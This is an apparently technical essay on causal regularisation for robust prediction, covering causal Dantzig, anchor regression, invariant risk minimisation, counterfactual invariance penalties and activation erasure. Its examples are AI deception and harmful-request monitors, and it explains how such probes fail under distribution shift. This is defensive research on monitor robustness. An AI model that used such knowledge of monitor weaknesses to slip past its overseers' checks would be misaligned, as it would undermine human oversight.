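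$$R_\Delta(\beta) = (\beta-\beta_{PA})^\top G_\Delta\,(\beta-\beta_{PA}), \qquad G_\Delta = \mathbb{E}[X^A X^{A\top}] - \mathbb{E}[X^0 X^{0\top}],$$

where the superscripts mark the environment. A developer can compute the penalty without knowing the causal graph, because it only takes the predictor's average error in each dataset.

Both parts of the objective are quadratic, so the minimum has a closed form. Let $Z_\Delta$ be the difference between the environments in $\mathbb{E}[XY]$, and let $G_+$ and $Z_+$ be the corresponding sums. Then

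$$\beta_\lambda = (G_+ + \lambda G_\Delta)^{-1}(Z_+ + \lambda Z_\Delta).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data, with equal weight for each environment.

The objective also has a second meaning, as a worst-case risk. Consider a future shift $\tilde A$ that is at most $\gamma$ times as strong as the observed one in every direction, in the sense that $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\tilde A)^2] \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top A)^2]$ for every $w$. The highest risk that such a shift can cause is $R_0 + \gamma R_\Delta$. Setting $\gamma = (1+\lambda)/2$ gives

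$$R_0 + \tfrac{1+\lambda}{2}\,(R_A - R_0) = \tfrac12 (R_A + R_0) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(R_A - R_0),$$

which is the objective itself. Among all linear predictors, $\beta_\lambda$ thus has the lowest worst-case risk over shifts up to $(1+\lambda)/2$ times as strong as the one in the training data. A penalty of $\lambda = 1$ prepares for a repeat of the observed shift and $\lambda = 11$ for one six times as strong. Strength refers to squared size here, so a shift four times as strong is typically twice as large.

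The guarantee covers only the directions in which the training environments differ, so a cue that never varied between them gets no penalty. It also assumes that shifts are additive. According to Kania and Wit, if shifts take some other form, the method protects only against their additive part. The proof is for squared error. The paper sketches a version for counts, using a rescaled squared error under which the causal model's risk is again constant, but the worst-case guarantee does not hold for this version without further assumptions.

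### The limit of an infinite penalty

As $\lambda$ grows, the pooled risk matters less and less, and the solution approaches $G_\Delta^{-1}Z_\Delta$. This is the causal Dantzig, an estimator that Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, had derived by another route. (The name comes from the Dantzig selector, an older method for choosing variables.) They start from a property they call inner-product invariance. With the causal weights, the average product of each covariate and the residual is the same in every environment:

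$$\mathbb{E}\big[X_k^A(Y^A - \beta_{PA}^\top X^A)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[X_k^0(Y^0 - \beta_{PA}^\top X^0)\big] \quad\text{for every covariate } k.$$

The product only has to be equal in both environments. It need not be zero, because a hidden common cause can make a covariate correlate with the residual, and a covariate that is an effect of the target always correlates with it. Subtracting one environment's product from the other's gives the equations $G_\Delta\beta = Z_\Delta$, one for each covariate. These are the least-squares equations with differences between environments in place of averages.

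In a simulation in the paper, one of three covariates causes the target, the other two are downstream of it, and a hidden variable confounds the relation. The environments have the same means and differ only in the variance of the covariate noise, which rises from 1 to 4. With 1,000 samples per environment, the causal Dantzig estimated weights of −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03, close to the true causal weights of 0, 1 and 0.

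The equations have a single solution only if $G_\Delta$ is invertible. This requires every covariate to shift in at least one environment, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call "a rather strong condition", especially with many covariates. Causal regularisation with a finite $\lambda$ needs only $G_+$ to be invertible, which it usually is when there are more examples than covariates. Where the environments do not differ, though, the weights depend only on the pooled data, so the solution is unique but not causal.

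### A worked example

Take a target with one cause and one effect. For a deception monitor, $X_1$ might be the strength of an incentive to lie, $Y$ how deceptive the answer is, and $X_2$ how flatly false its wording is:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_2 .$$

All three noise terms are independent and have variance 1. In the second environment, independent shifts with mean zero add a variance of 1 to $X_1$ and a variance of 3 to $X_2$.

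With weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the residual in the second environment is

$$Y - \beta_1X_1 - \beta_2X_2 = (1-\beta_1-\beta_2)X_1 + (1-\beta_2)\varepsilon_Y - \beta_2(\varepsilon_2 + A_2).$$

In the reference environment $A_2$ is zero and $X_1$ has a variance of 1 instead of 2. The risk difference is therefore

$$R_\Delta = (1-\beta_1-\beta_2)^2 + 3\beta_2^2 ,$$

where the first term comes from the shift in $X_1$ and the second from the shift in $X_2$. It is zero only at the causal weights, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$. Adding the pooled risk gives the full objective,

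$$\tfrac12\Big[(3+\lambda)(1-\beta_1-\beta_2)^2 + 2(1-\beta_2)^2 + (5+3\lambda)\beta_2^2\Big].$$

The first term vanishes if the weights add up to 1, so the solution has the form $(1-b,\, b)$. Minimising the other two terms gives

$$b = \frac{2}{7+3\lambda}.$$

Least squares puts a weight of 2/7 on the effect $X_2$ because $X_2$ contains information about $\varepsilon_Y$, the part of the target that $X_1$ cannot predict. As the penalty grows, the weight on $X_2$ falls towards zero.

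If the shift in $X_2$ has variance $v$ in deployment, the risk is $(1-b)^2 + b^2(1+v)$. The shift in $X_1$ does not affect the risk because the weights add up to 1.

| Penalty | Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Risk with no shift ($v=0$) | Risk with the training shift ($v=3$) | Risk with a much larger shift ($v=100$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ (least squares) | 0.714 and 0.286 | 0.592 | 0.837 | 8.755 |
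| $\lambda = 11$ | 0.950 and 0.050 | 0.905 | 0.913 | 1.155 |
| $\lambda \to \infty$ (causal Dantzig) | 1 and 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When nothing shifts, the more robust methods have considerably higher risk than least squares, by 53% with $\lambda = 11$ and 69% with the causal weights. Least squares still has the lowest risk of the three under a shift as large as the one in training. Its risk is higher than that of $\lambda = 11$ only when $v$ exceeds about 4, and higher than that of the causal weights only when $v$ exceeds 5. At $v = 100$, its risk is almost nine times theirs.

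The predictor with $\lambda = 11$ has a guarantee for shifts up to six times as strong as the training shift, or up to $v = 18$. Its risk at $v = 18$ is 0.95, the lowest any linear predictor can achieve there, while least squares has a risk of 2.06. Beyond $v = 38$, the causal weights have lower risk than this predictor. The choice of predictor therefore depends on how far the developer expects conditions to move, which can't be determined from the training data.

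### Anchor regression

A closely related method makes the same trade with different information. For anchor regression, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assume that the developer has measured a variable that influences the system without being influenced by it, such as the location or the experimental batch of each example. They call it the anchor. The method splits each residual into the part that a linear function of the anchor can predict, written $P_A$, and the remainder, and then gives the two parts different weights:

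$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\big].$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is least squares. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, it becomes the method of instrumental variables, which estimates a causal effect from only the variation in the inputs that the anchor explains. For values in between, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the worst-case risk over shifts up to $\gamma$ times as strong as those the anchor caused in training. Kania and Wit took their definition of a stronger shift from this theorem.

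An example in the paper shows that causal weights can be too cautious even when the spurious relation comes from a hidden common cause and not from an effect of the target. The anchor $A$ is +1 or −1, $H$ is hidden, and

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y .$$

The causal weight is 1, while least squares gives 1.67 because $X$ carries information about $H$. If $X$ shifts by a fixed amount $t$ in deployment, the causal weight has a risk of 5 whatever the value of $t$. The risk of least squares is 3.2 at $t = 0$ and rises to 5 at $t = 2$, which is twice the size of the training shifts. At $t = 1.8$, the best weight is about 1.4, between the causal and least squares weights.

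In a second example, where the hidden variable itself shifts, the causal weight did worse than least squares at every size of shift. Causal weights are reliable under changes to the inputs, but not under changes to the target or to its unobserved causes. In the deception example, the incentives that raise the rate of uninstructed lies are one such unobserved cause if none of the monitor's inputs records them.

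Anchor regression has an advantage here because its anchor may directly influence the target and the hidden variables, and the guarantee then covers larger shifts of the same kind. Kania and Wit have to rule out any direct influence on the target.

This advantage depends on having an informative anchor, but often the developer knows only which dataset an example came from. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* that if this label is the anchor, the penalty reduces to the squared difference between the average residuals in the two environments, which is a single constraint however many covariates there are. In the worked example, the shifts have mean zero, so the average residual is zero in both environments whatever the weights. Anchor regression would therefore return the least-squares solution at every $\gamma$ and leave $X_2$ with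 its full weight. Causal regularisation compares squared errors, so it also detects changes in variance.

### Two shifted environments

Real datasets rarely include an undisturbed reference environment. A developer may have logs from two deployments, each unusual in its own way, and the risk difference can then fail badly as a penalty. Suppose that one environment shifts only $X_1$, by a variance of 1, and the other shifts only $X_2$, by a variance of 3. In the worked example, the difference between the two risks becomes

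$$R_\Delta = (1-\beta_1-\beta_2)^2 - 3\beta_2^2 .$$

More weight on $X_2$ can now make this difference in risk increasingly negative, so minimising it would encourage the dependence that the penalty should remove. Taking the absolute value would not help much, because equal risk in two environments does not by itself show that a predictor has stopped using an unstable cue. For example, a predictor with weights of 1.73 on $X_1$ and 1 on $X_2$ still uses $X_2$, but the difference is zero because its risk happens to be equally large, at 7, in both environments.

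Berarducci and colleagues solve this problem by searching for the weights $\beta^\star$ at which the gradient of $R_\Delta$ is zero, which means that a small change to any weight would affect both risks equally. These weights satisfy $G_\Delta\beta^\star = Z_\Delta$, as in the causal Dantzig, and in the example they are the causal weights, 1 and 0. They are a saddle point of $R_\Delta$ rather than a minimum, because $R_\Delta$ rises in one direction, where $G_\Delta$ has an eigenvalue of about 1.3, and falls in another, where the eigenvalue is about −2.3.

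The remedy is to replace each eigenvalue with its absolute value. With $|G_\Delta|$ for the resulting matrix, the convexified risk difference is

$$R_\Delta^{\text{conv}}(\beta) = (\beta-\beta^\star)^\top\,|G_\Delta|\,(\beta-\beta^\star).$$

This function rises in every direction in which the environments differ, whichever has the larger shift. It replaces $R_\Delta$ in the objective, and the solution still has a closed form. If one environment is at least as variable as the other in every direction, as in the original worked example, all the eigenvalues are positive or zero and the replacement changes nothing.

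The new version also drops the linear causal model. It assumes only that the inputs and the target have finite variances in both environments, so their relation can otherwise take any form. In one of the paper's simulations, $X_2$ is an effect of the target in one environment and a cause in the other. The predictor is still a weighted sum, but its inputs can include transformed covariates, such as squares or splines, to capture curved relations.

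A worst-case guarantee survives all this. Let $M_e$ be the matrix of average products among all the covariates and the target in environment $e$. The objective equals the highest risk over all environments that satisfy

$$M_e \preceq \tfrac12 M_+ + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}M_\Delta^{\text{conv}},$$

where $M_+$ is the sum of the two training matrices, $M_\Delta^{\text{conv}}$ is the convexified form of their difference, and $\preceq$ means that the right side is at least as large in every direction.

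This result is more general than Kania and Wit's but harder to use. Their condition is easy to interpret because it requires the same inputs to shift in the same directions, by up to a certain multiple. The new condition describes future environments by a bound on a matrix. A developer can check whether a dataset satisfies this bound after collecting and labelling it, but would struggle to judge in advance whether next month's conversations will.

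Without a causal model, there is also no reason to think that $\beta^\star$ describes causes. Berarducci and colleagues prove that it equals the causal weights under three further conditions:

- The average of the target given its causal parents is a linear function of them and the same in every environment.
- Inner-product invariance holds, as it does for the causal Dantzig.
- The matrix $G_\Delta$ is invertible, so the environments differ in every direction.

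The first condition is weaker than it may look, because it restricts only the average of the target. Inner-product invariance also restricts other parts of the target's distribution. In the worked example, the average product of $X_2$ and the causal residual is the variance of $\varepsilon_Y$, so if the target were noisier in one environment than in the other, the condition would fail and the penalty would lead to weights other than the causal ones. The same happens if a shift acts on the target directly, and in a simulation of that case the weights ended up far from the causal ones. Such weights may still predict well, but making the model robust is then a different goal from recovering the causal weights.

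### Choosing the strength

A developer who can specify how large a shift to prepare for can calculate the penalty $\lambda$ instead of tuning it. In Kania and Wit's setting, protection against shifts $\gamma$ times as strong as the observed one requires $\lambda = 2\gamma - 1$. If the size of future shifts is unknown, they recommend cross-validation with an unusual criterion, the absolute risk difference. They split the data from each environment into parts, fit the predictor for each candidate $\lambda$ on all but one part, and compute this difference on the part left out. They then choose the $\lambda$ with the smallest average difference. Berarducci and colleagues do the same with the convexified version.

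The usual criterion, held-out accuracy, would favour small penalties, since least squares predicts the pooled data best. Held-out stability favours large penalties. In the worked example, the risk difference is $3b^2$, which shrinks as $\lambda$ increases, so with enough data this procedure will always move towards the causal Dantzig. Berarducci and colleagues ran a simulation with the same causal graph, and cross-validation selected $\lambda = 30$, the largest value they tested. The procedure selects the most stable predictor that the sample is large enough to estimate, without weighing robustness against accuracy.

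Sampling error is the reason to keep the penalty finite. The causal Dantzig divides by a difference between two estimated matrices, which is small and noisy if the environments are similar. In Kania and Wit's simulations with 250 or 1,000 samples per environment, the causal Dantzig varied so much that a finite penalty often gave a much lower risk, even on test data with shifts up to 1,000 times as strong as those in training. They also prove that the gap between the estimated and true worst-case risk shrinks with the square root of the smaller sample size. For a given sample, the margin of error grows in proportion to the strength of the shift, so guarantees against very large shifts need a lot of data.

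Causal regularisation had a lower risk than the causal Dantzig in two tests on real data. In the first, Kania and Wit predicted the quantity of fish sold at New York's Fulton market from the price, with stormy and fair days as the two environments. They trained on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays and tested on Wednesdays. Causal regularisation had the lower risk in all 1,000 resamples of the test data. In the second, they predicted the activity of one yeast gene from ten others, using 262 measurements of normal yeast and 1,479 of yeast with a gene deleted. Causal regularisation had the lower risk in all 25 test sets.

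Both comparisons leave out pooled least squares, the predictor a developer would otherwise use. They therefore show that a moderate penalty can beat an infinite one, but not that using a penalty is better than using none. Berarducci and colleagues included least squares in their own test on human cells with altered genes. With the full training sample, it was slightly more accurate than the cross-validated penalty in most of the new environments.

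## How can such a penalty be applied to text and activations?

Text and activations do not come as a list of named variables, so a penalty on them needs another kind of supervision. When the inputs were an incentive and the wording of an answer, a zero weight on the wording had a clear meaning. A probe's input is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a concept such as harmfulness is usually spread over many of them, so it makes little sense to ask whether one coordinate causes the target. Words can be named, but their relevance depends on context, as "kill" matters in a threat but not in a question about a Python process. A developer can still compute a probe's risk difference between two datasets, but interpreting that penalty causally requires the datasets to differ in every direction of activation space, which is hard to achieve when there are thousands of directions.

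Developers can record which environment each example came from, label the unwanted attribute in each example, or mark individual words as relevant or irrelevant.

### Environment labels

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only the environment labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, designed it for inputs such as pixels, where a causal graph over the individual inputs would be awkward. They split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ on top of it:

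$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The sum is the ordinary training loss. The constraint requires that refitting the classifier on the same features in any one environment would not improve it there. A feature whose relation to the target changes between environments breaks the constraint, because the best classifier then differs from one to another.

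Solving this exactly is hard, since every candidate $\Phi$ requires a separate fit in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty for being far from the optimum. The obvious choice would be the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier, but this behaves badly. If $\Phi$ shrinks a spurious cue to a hundredth of its size, the best classifier multiplies the cue's weight by a hundred to compensate, so the distance grows as the cue fades and drops to zero only when the cue is completely gone. The gradient of the risk has no such jump. There is also some redundancy to remove, because doubling $\Phi$ and halving $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged. For linear predictors, the researchers prove that $w$ can be a single number fixed at 1. The practical version, called IRMv1, is

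$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and outputs the final score. The dummy scale $w$ multiplies that score and stays fixed during training. The derivative of the risk in environment $e$ with respect to $w$ shows whether scaling all the scores slightly up or down would reduce that risk.

A small invented example shows why a cue of varying strength produces a non-zero gradient. Let the label and the cue both be +1 or −1, and let them agree with probability $p_e$ in environment $e$. The classifier gives the cue a weight $a$, so its confidence in the label that the cue suggests is $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative is

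$$\frac{\partial R^e}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} = a\,\big(\sigma(a) - p_e\big).$$

The derivative is zero if the classifier ignores the cue, or if its confidence equals the rate at which the cue is right. Suppose an instruction to lie agrees with the label "deceptive" 80% of the time in one environment and 90% of the time in another of equal size. Ordinary training settles on a confidence of 85%, which corresponds to a weight of about 1.73. The derivative is then +0.087 in the first environment, where the classifier is overconfident, and −0.087 in the second, where it is underconfident. The two cancel in the pooled risk, so ordinary training stops there. Their squares still add up to a positive number, and only a weight of zero makes both derivatives zero.

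If some feature of the wording is right 75% of the time in both environments, a classifier can use it at 75% confidence without any penalty. This feature predicts less well than the instruction in both environments, with a total risk of 1.12 compared with 0.85, so a classifier that uses only the wording has a lower IRMv1 loss than one that uses only the instruction only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 20. The squared gradients are small, which is one reason the penalty may need a large multiplier.

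IRM also differs from causal regularisation in what it compares. Arjovsky and colleagues use the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ and raise the variance of the target's noise from 10 in one environment to 20 in the other. A predictor that uses only the cause $X_1$, with the correct weight of 1, then has a risk of 10 in one and 20 in the other. The risk difference treats this as a fault. The IRM penalty is zero, because for squared error the derivative is

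$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))\,f(X)\big],$$

which vanishes whenever the predictor's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. A predictor fitted to both inputs would give $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other, so it cannot be optimal in both. This tolerance of unequal noise is useful for monitors, since some kinds of conversation are probably harder to judge than others for reasons unrelated to spurious cues.

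Applying IRM to a probe takes little extra work. Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained only a linear classifier on the 768 numbers it produces for each text, which is the same arrangement as a linear probe. Their method did not require anyone to identify the cue, but it did require the cue's strength to vary across environments. If every lie in every environment follows an instruction and no honest answer does, then $p_e = 1$ throughout, and a growing weight on the instruction drives both the risk and the penalty towards zero. Each environment also contributes only one equation, so with two environments and thousands of weights, many other predictors satisfy the condition.

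### Labels for the unwanted attribute

A developer who can name the spurious cue can label it directly. Call the attribute $Z$, and let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$ and nothing else had been interfered with. Veitch and colleagues define a predictor $f$ as counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all values } z, z'.$$

A classifier can be highly accurate without having this property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example with a target $T$ and an irrelevant attribute $N$, each 0 or 1. The score $T + 0.5N$ is at least 1 for every positive case and at most 0.5 for every negative one. Its AUROC is therefore 1, the same as for $T$ alone, even though the score changes whenever $N$ does.

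The definition compares two versions of the same text, and a dataset normally contains only one of them. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences that a developer can check in ordinary data with labels for $Y$ and $Z$. They divide the text into a part that $Z$ influences and a part that it does not. A counterfactually invariant predictor uses only the part that $Z$ does not influence. How this part relates to $Z$ statistically depends on the causal graph:

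| How the data arose | What invariance implies |
|---|---|
| The target causes the text (anti-causal) | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The text causes the target, and a common cause links $Y$ and $Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| The text causes the target, selection links $Y$ and $Z$, and the link is purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among examples with the same value of".

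When a monitor screens for harmful requests, the text it reads depends on both the user's intent $Y$ and the topic $Z$, such as whether the request concerns computer security. If the developer collected most of the harmful examples from hacking forums, intent and topic are correlated. The part of the text that reflects only intent is then also correlated with topic, but only because intent is. This correlation disappears among requests with the same intent, which gives the conditional rule.

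For helpfulness votes, the causal direction is reversed, since the quality of a review influences the votes. Praise is linked to the votes only through the type of product, as in the earlier comparison of books and clothes. Quality and praise are unrelated overall, so a predictor based on quality should be independent of praise. But they are related among reviews with the same label, because a badly written review that still got many votes is more likely to be about a book, and so to contain praise.

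To turn either condition into a penalty, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. It relies on a kernel $k(s,t)$, a function that is largest when two scores are equal and falls as they move apart. In its standard squared form,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,t)],$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $t$ and $t'$ from $Q$. It compares the similarity of scores within each group with the similarity between the groups. For common kernels, such as the Gaussian, the result is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Writing $P_z$ for the distribution of the predictor's scores when $Z = z$, and $P_{z,y}$ for the distribution when also $Y = y$, the two penalties are

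$$\text{marginal} = \mathrm{MMD}(P_0, P_1), \qquad \text{conditional} = \mathrm{MMD}(P_{0,0}, P_{1,0}) + \mathrm{MMD}(P_{0,1}, P_{1,1}).$$

The developer chooses one penalty, multiplies it by $\lambda$ and adds it to the cross-entropy loss on each training batch. Veitch and colleagues also call this "causal regularization", although it doesn't use a risk difference and needs only one environment.

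### Why the wrong condition removes real signal

Suppose that the harmful-request monitor has 1,000 training examples:

| | Security topic | Other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 400 |

A perfect monitor flags 80% of the security requests and 20% of the others, because those are the shares that are harmful. The conditional penalty is zero for this monitor, since it flags all harmful requests and no harmless ones, whatever the topic. The marginal penalty is positive, because it compares the topics' overall score distributions, and the squared distance between them is 0.28 with scores of 0 and 1 and a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

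Fully enforcing the marginal condition would require a monitor to flag both topics at the same rate, which limits its accuracy to 70%. It could reach 70% by flagging every harmful request on other topics but only a quarter of the harmful security requests, so that it flags 20% of the requests on each topic. A crude monitor that flagged every security request and nothing else would be right 80% of the time. The wrong penalty can therefore leave a monitor less accurate on its training data than one that uses only the spurious cue.

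The conditional penalty can be equally destructive on data with the same four counts. In this example, the rows are reviews with many or few helpful votes, and the columns are reviews with or without praise. Half the reviews in each column are well written. Among reviews with praise, all of the well-written ones and 60% of the others get many votes. Among reviews without praise, 40% of the well-written ones and none of the others do. The counts are again 400, 100, 100 and 400.

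A predictor that uses only writing quality is counterfactually invariant here, and its marginal penalty is zero. But among reviews with many votes, 62.5% of those with praise are well written, compared with 100% of those without, so its conditional penalty is positive. The predictor could bring the conditional penalty to zero only by giving every review the same score.

The developer cannot tell from the counts which penalty is right, so they have to know how the data were generated. For a monitor, this can depend on what the label records. The intent of the person who wrote the request is a cause of the text, whereas an annotator's verdict on the request is an effect of it.

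The instruction to lie fits neither of these graphs, because it causes the deception. Removing it changes whether the model lies, and a correct monitor's score should change too, so strict counterfactual invariance is the wrong goal. The conditional rule still makes sense as a heuristic. It lets the instruction affect the score through the lie, but penalises a probe that detects traces of the instruction and scores an honest answer higher because of them. However, comparing scores within each label requires examples of all four combinations of instruction and label, and two of these are missing if the model lies exactly when it is told to.

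Even the right condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance, because it constrains only the distribution of scores, not the score of each text. If changing the topic raised half the scores and lowered the other half by matching amounts, the distribution could stay the same. Invariance can also discard useful information. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which makes the review more helpful, but a predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm cannot use that detail because it depends on the enthusiasm.

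For anti-causal data, Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest risk in training also has the lowest risk of any invariant predictor in deployment, provided that deployment changes only the non-causal association between $Y$ and $Z$. The proof also assumes that the share of positive cases stays the same. This assumption often fails for monitors, because they are often trained on balanced data and then run on traffic that is almost entirely harmless.

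### Lists of causal and spurious words

The most direct penalty applies to individual words. In *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021) sort words into causal and spurious by having a person judge whether replacing a word would change the label. In the film review "the film directed by Spielberg is incredibly interesting", changing "interesting" to "boring" makes the review negative, so "interesting" is causal. "Spielberg" is spurious because the review stays positive with another director's name, even though "Spielberg" may be common in positive reviews.

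With $C$ for the causal words, $S$ for the spurious ones and $R$ for the rest, the training objective is

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x),y) + \frac{\lambda_c}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C} w_i^2 + \frac{\lambda_s}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} w_i^2 + \frac{\lambda_r}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R} w_i^2,$$

where $J$ is the prediction loss and $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$. Dividing by the number of words in each group makes each term an average, so a long list does not incur a larger penalty merely because of its length. The developer sets $\lambda_s$ high and $\lambda_c$ low, or sets $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_r$ to zero and penalises only the spurious words. The idea resembles the lasso penalty of Bahadori and colleagues, with human judgement in place of a neural network.

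In the Spielberg example, an ordinary classifier gave the name a weight of 0.874 and "interesting" a weight of 0.576. With the penalty, the name's weight fell to 0.290 and the weight of "interesting" rose to 0.712. The weight of "interesting", the causal word, probably rose because both words had helped predict the same positive reviews, and the penalty limited how much the classifier could use the name.

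This method requires a classifier with one weight per word, such as a logistic regression on word counts. A probe has no such weights, since each coordinate of its input mixes information from many words. The replacement test also assumes that a word has the same role everywhere, but in a long conversation, whether "kill" is causal depends on what the user wants to kill. Wang and colleagues restrict their criteria to short texts such as single sentences, where the assumption is more plausible.

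### Erasing an attribute from activations

For a linear probe, a developer with labels for $Z$ can remove the attribute from the activations before training. This is strictly a hard constraint, not a penalty, but it serves the same purpose as a penalty of infinite strength. An early method trains a linear classifier to predict $Z$, then uses a projection to remove the activations' component along that classifier's direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Null It Out* that a new classifier can often still recover the attribute from other directions, so they repeat the procedure.

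*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed a single projection that removes the difference between the average activations with and without the attribute. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one step can be enough. The following three conditions are equivalent:

- The average activation is the same for every value of $Z$.
- Every coordinate has zero covariance with $Z$.
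- No linear predictor of $Z$ beats a constant one under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy.

The main step of the proof replaces each example's score with the average score of its class. Under a convex loss, this cannot increase the expected loss. If the class averages are equal, every example then gets the same score, so a constant predictor does at least as well as the original one.

Many projections achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average:

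$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. $P$ then picks out the direction that correlates with $Z$, $W^{+}$ returns the result to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from the activation. A probe trained on $r(x)$ cannot use a linear trace of the attribute.

Erasure of this kind enforces a linear version of the marginal condition, so it can also remove real signal. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied this in image embeddings that hospitals might share for research. They split the covariance between the activations and the attribute into three parts:

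$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Here $q$ is the share of examples with $Y=1$. Among examples with $Y=y$, $c_y$ is the covariance of the activations with $Z$, $\rho_y$ is the share that have the attribute, and $\mu_y$ is the average activation. The last term points in the direction that separates the two values of the target.

For the 1,000 requests above, the last term is $0.15\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. If the activations encode harmfulness clearly and contain no information about the topic beyond what harmfulness implies, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are zero and only this term remains. Erasing the "topic" with LEACE then deletes the whole linear difference between harmful and harmless requests.

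He and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. If $Y$ and $Z$ are correlated and the erased activations still carry a linear signal about the target, the attribute must be linearly detectable either overall or within at least one label. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the directions $c_0$ and $c_1$. The developer needs both labels to fit it, but it then applies the same transformation to every new example without labels.

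Klein used the same idea on language models. One kind of probe was trained by first removing the differences in average activation due to the unwanted attribute within each class, and then fitting a logistic regression. In one setting, the probe classified biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and the unwanted attribute was the person's gender. Removing these differences made the probes less sensitive to the attribute but did not eliminate the sensitivity.

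Several weaknesses could explain such a remainder. The mathematical guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the transformation. According to He and colleagues, the squared error on new data grows with the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples. This ratio is large for a probe with thousands of inputs and a few thousand examples. Linear erasure also leaves nonlinear traces, so a small neural network might still recover the attribute. And if the instruction and the lie coincide in every training example, erasing one also erases the other.

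### Shared and environment-specific directions

The penalties so far look for a single predictor that works everywhere. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, pointed out that even a good invariant predictor is rarely the best one in a particular environment, because it ignores cues that happen to be useful there. They train a predictor of the form

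$$f^e(X) = g(X) + M^e h(X),$$

where $g$ is the same in all environments and the matrix $M^e$ adjusts the use of the unstable features $h$. A penalty pushes $g$ and $h$ towards independence among examples with the same label. It needs environment labels but no labels for the unwanted attribute.

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, apply a similar split to directions in a language model's activations. They argue that a direction can fail in a new context either because it picked up a spurious cue or because the model represents the same concept differently there. An invariance penalty deals only with spurious cues and may discard context-specific structure that belongs to the concept. Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), learns one direction shared across environments and another for each environment. For a monitor of harmful requests,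 the two environments might be plain requests and requests disguised as role-play.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the activation vector $h_i$ at the last token of each prompt in one layer, with its label $y_i$ and environment $e_i$.
2. Start with a shared vector $w_0$ and one vector $w_e$ per environment. Subtract from each $w_e$ the part that is parallel to $w_0$, which leaves the residual $w_e^{\perp}$. Scale $w_0$ and each residual to length 1, written $\hat w_0$ and $\hat w_e^{\perp}$.
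3. Compute a shared score and a combined score for each example, where $b_s$ and $b_c$ are constants:

$$s_i = \hat w_0^\top h_i + b_s, \qquad c_i = \hat w_0^\top h_i + \hat w_{e_i}^{\perp\top} h_i + b_c .$$

4. Adjust all the vectors together to minimise the objective below.
5. In use, apply the shared score alone, or the combined score if the environment is known.

With $\ell$ for cross-entropy and a bar for the average over environments, the objective is

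$$\lambda_{\text{joint}}\,\overline{\mathbb{E}_e[\ell(c_i,y_i)]} \;+\; \lambda_{\text{env}}\,\overline{\mathbb{E}_e[\ell(\hat w_e^{\perp\top}h_i,\,y_i)]} \;+\; \lambda_R\,\Omega .$$

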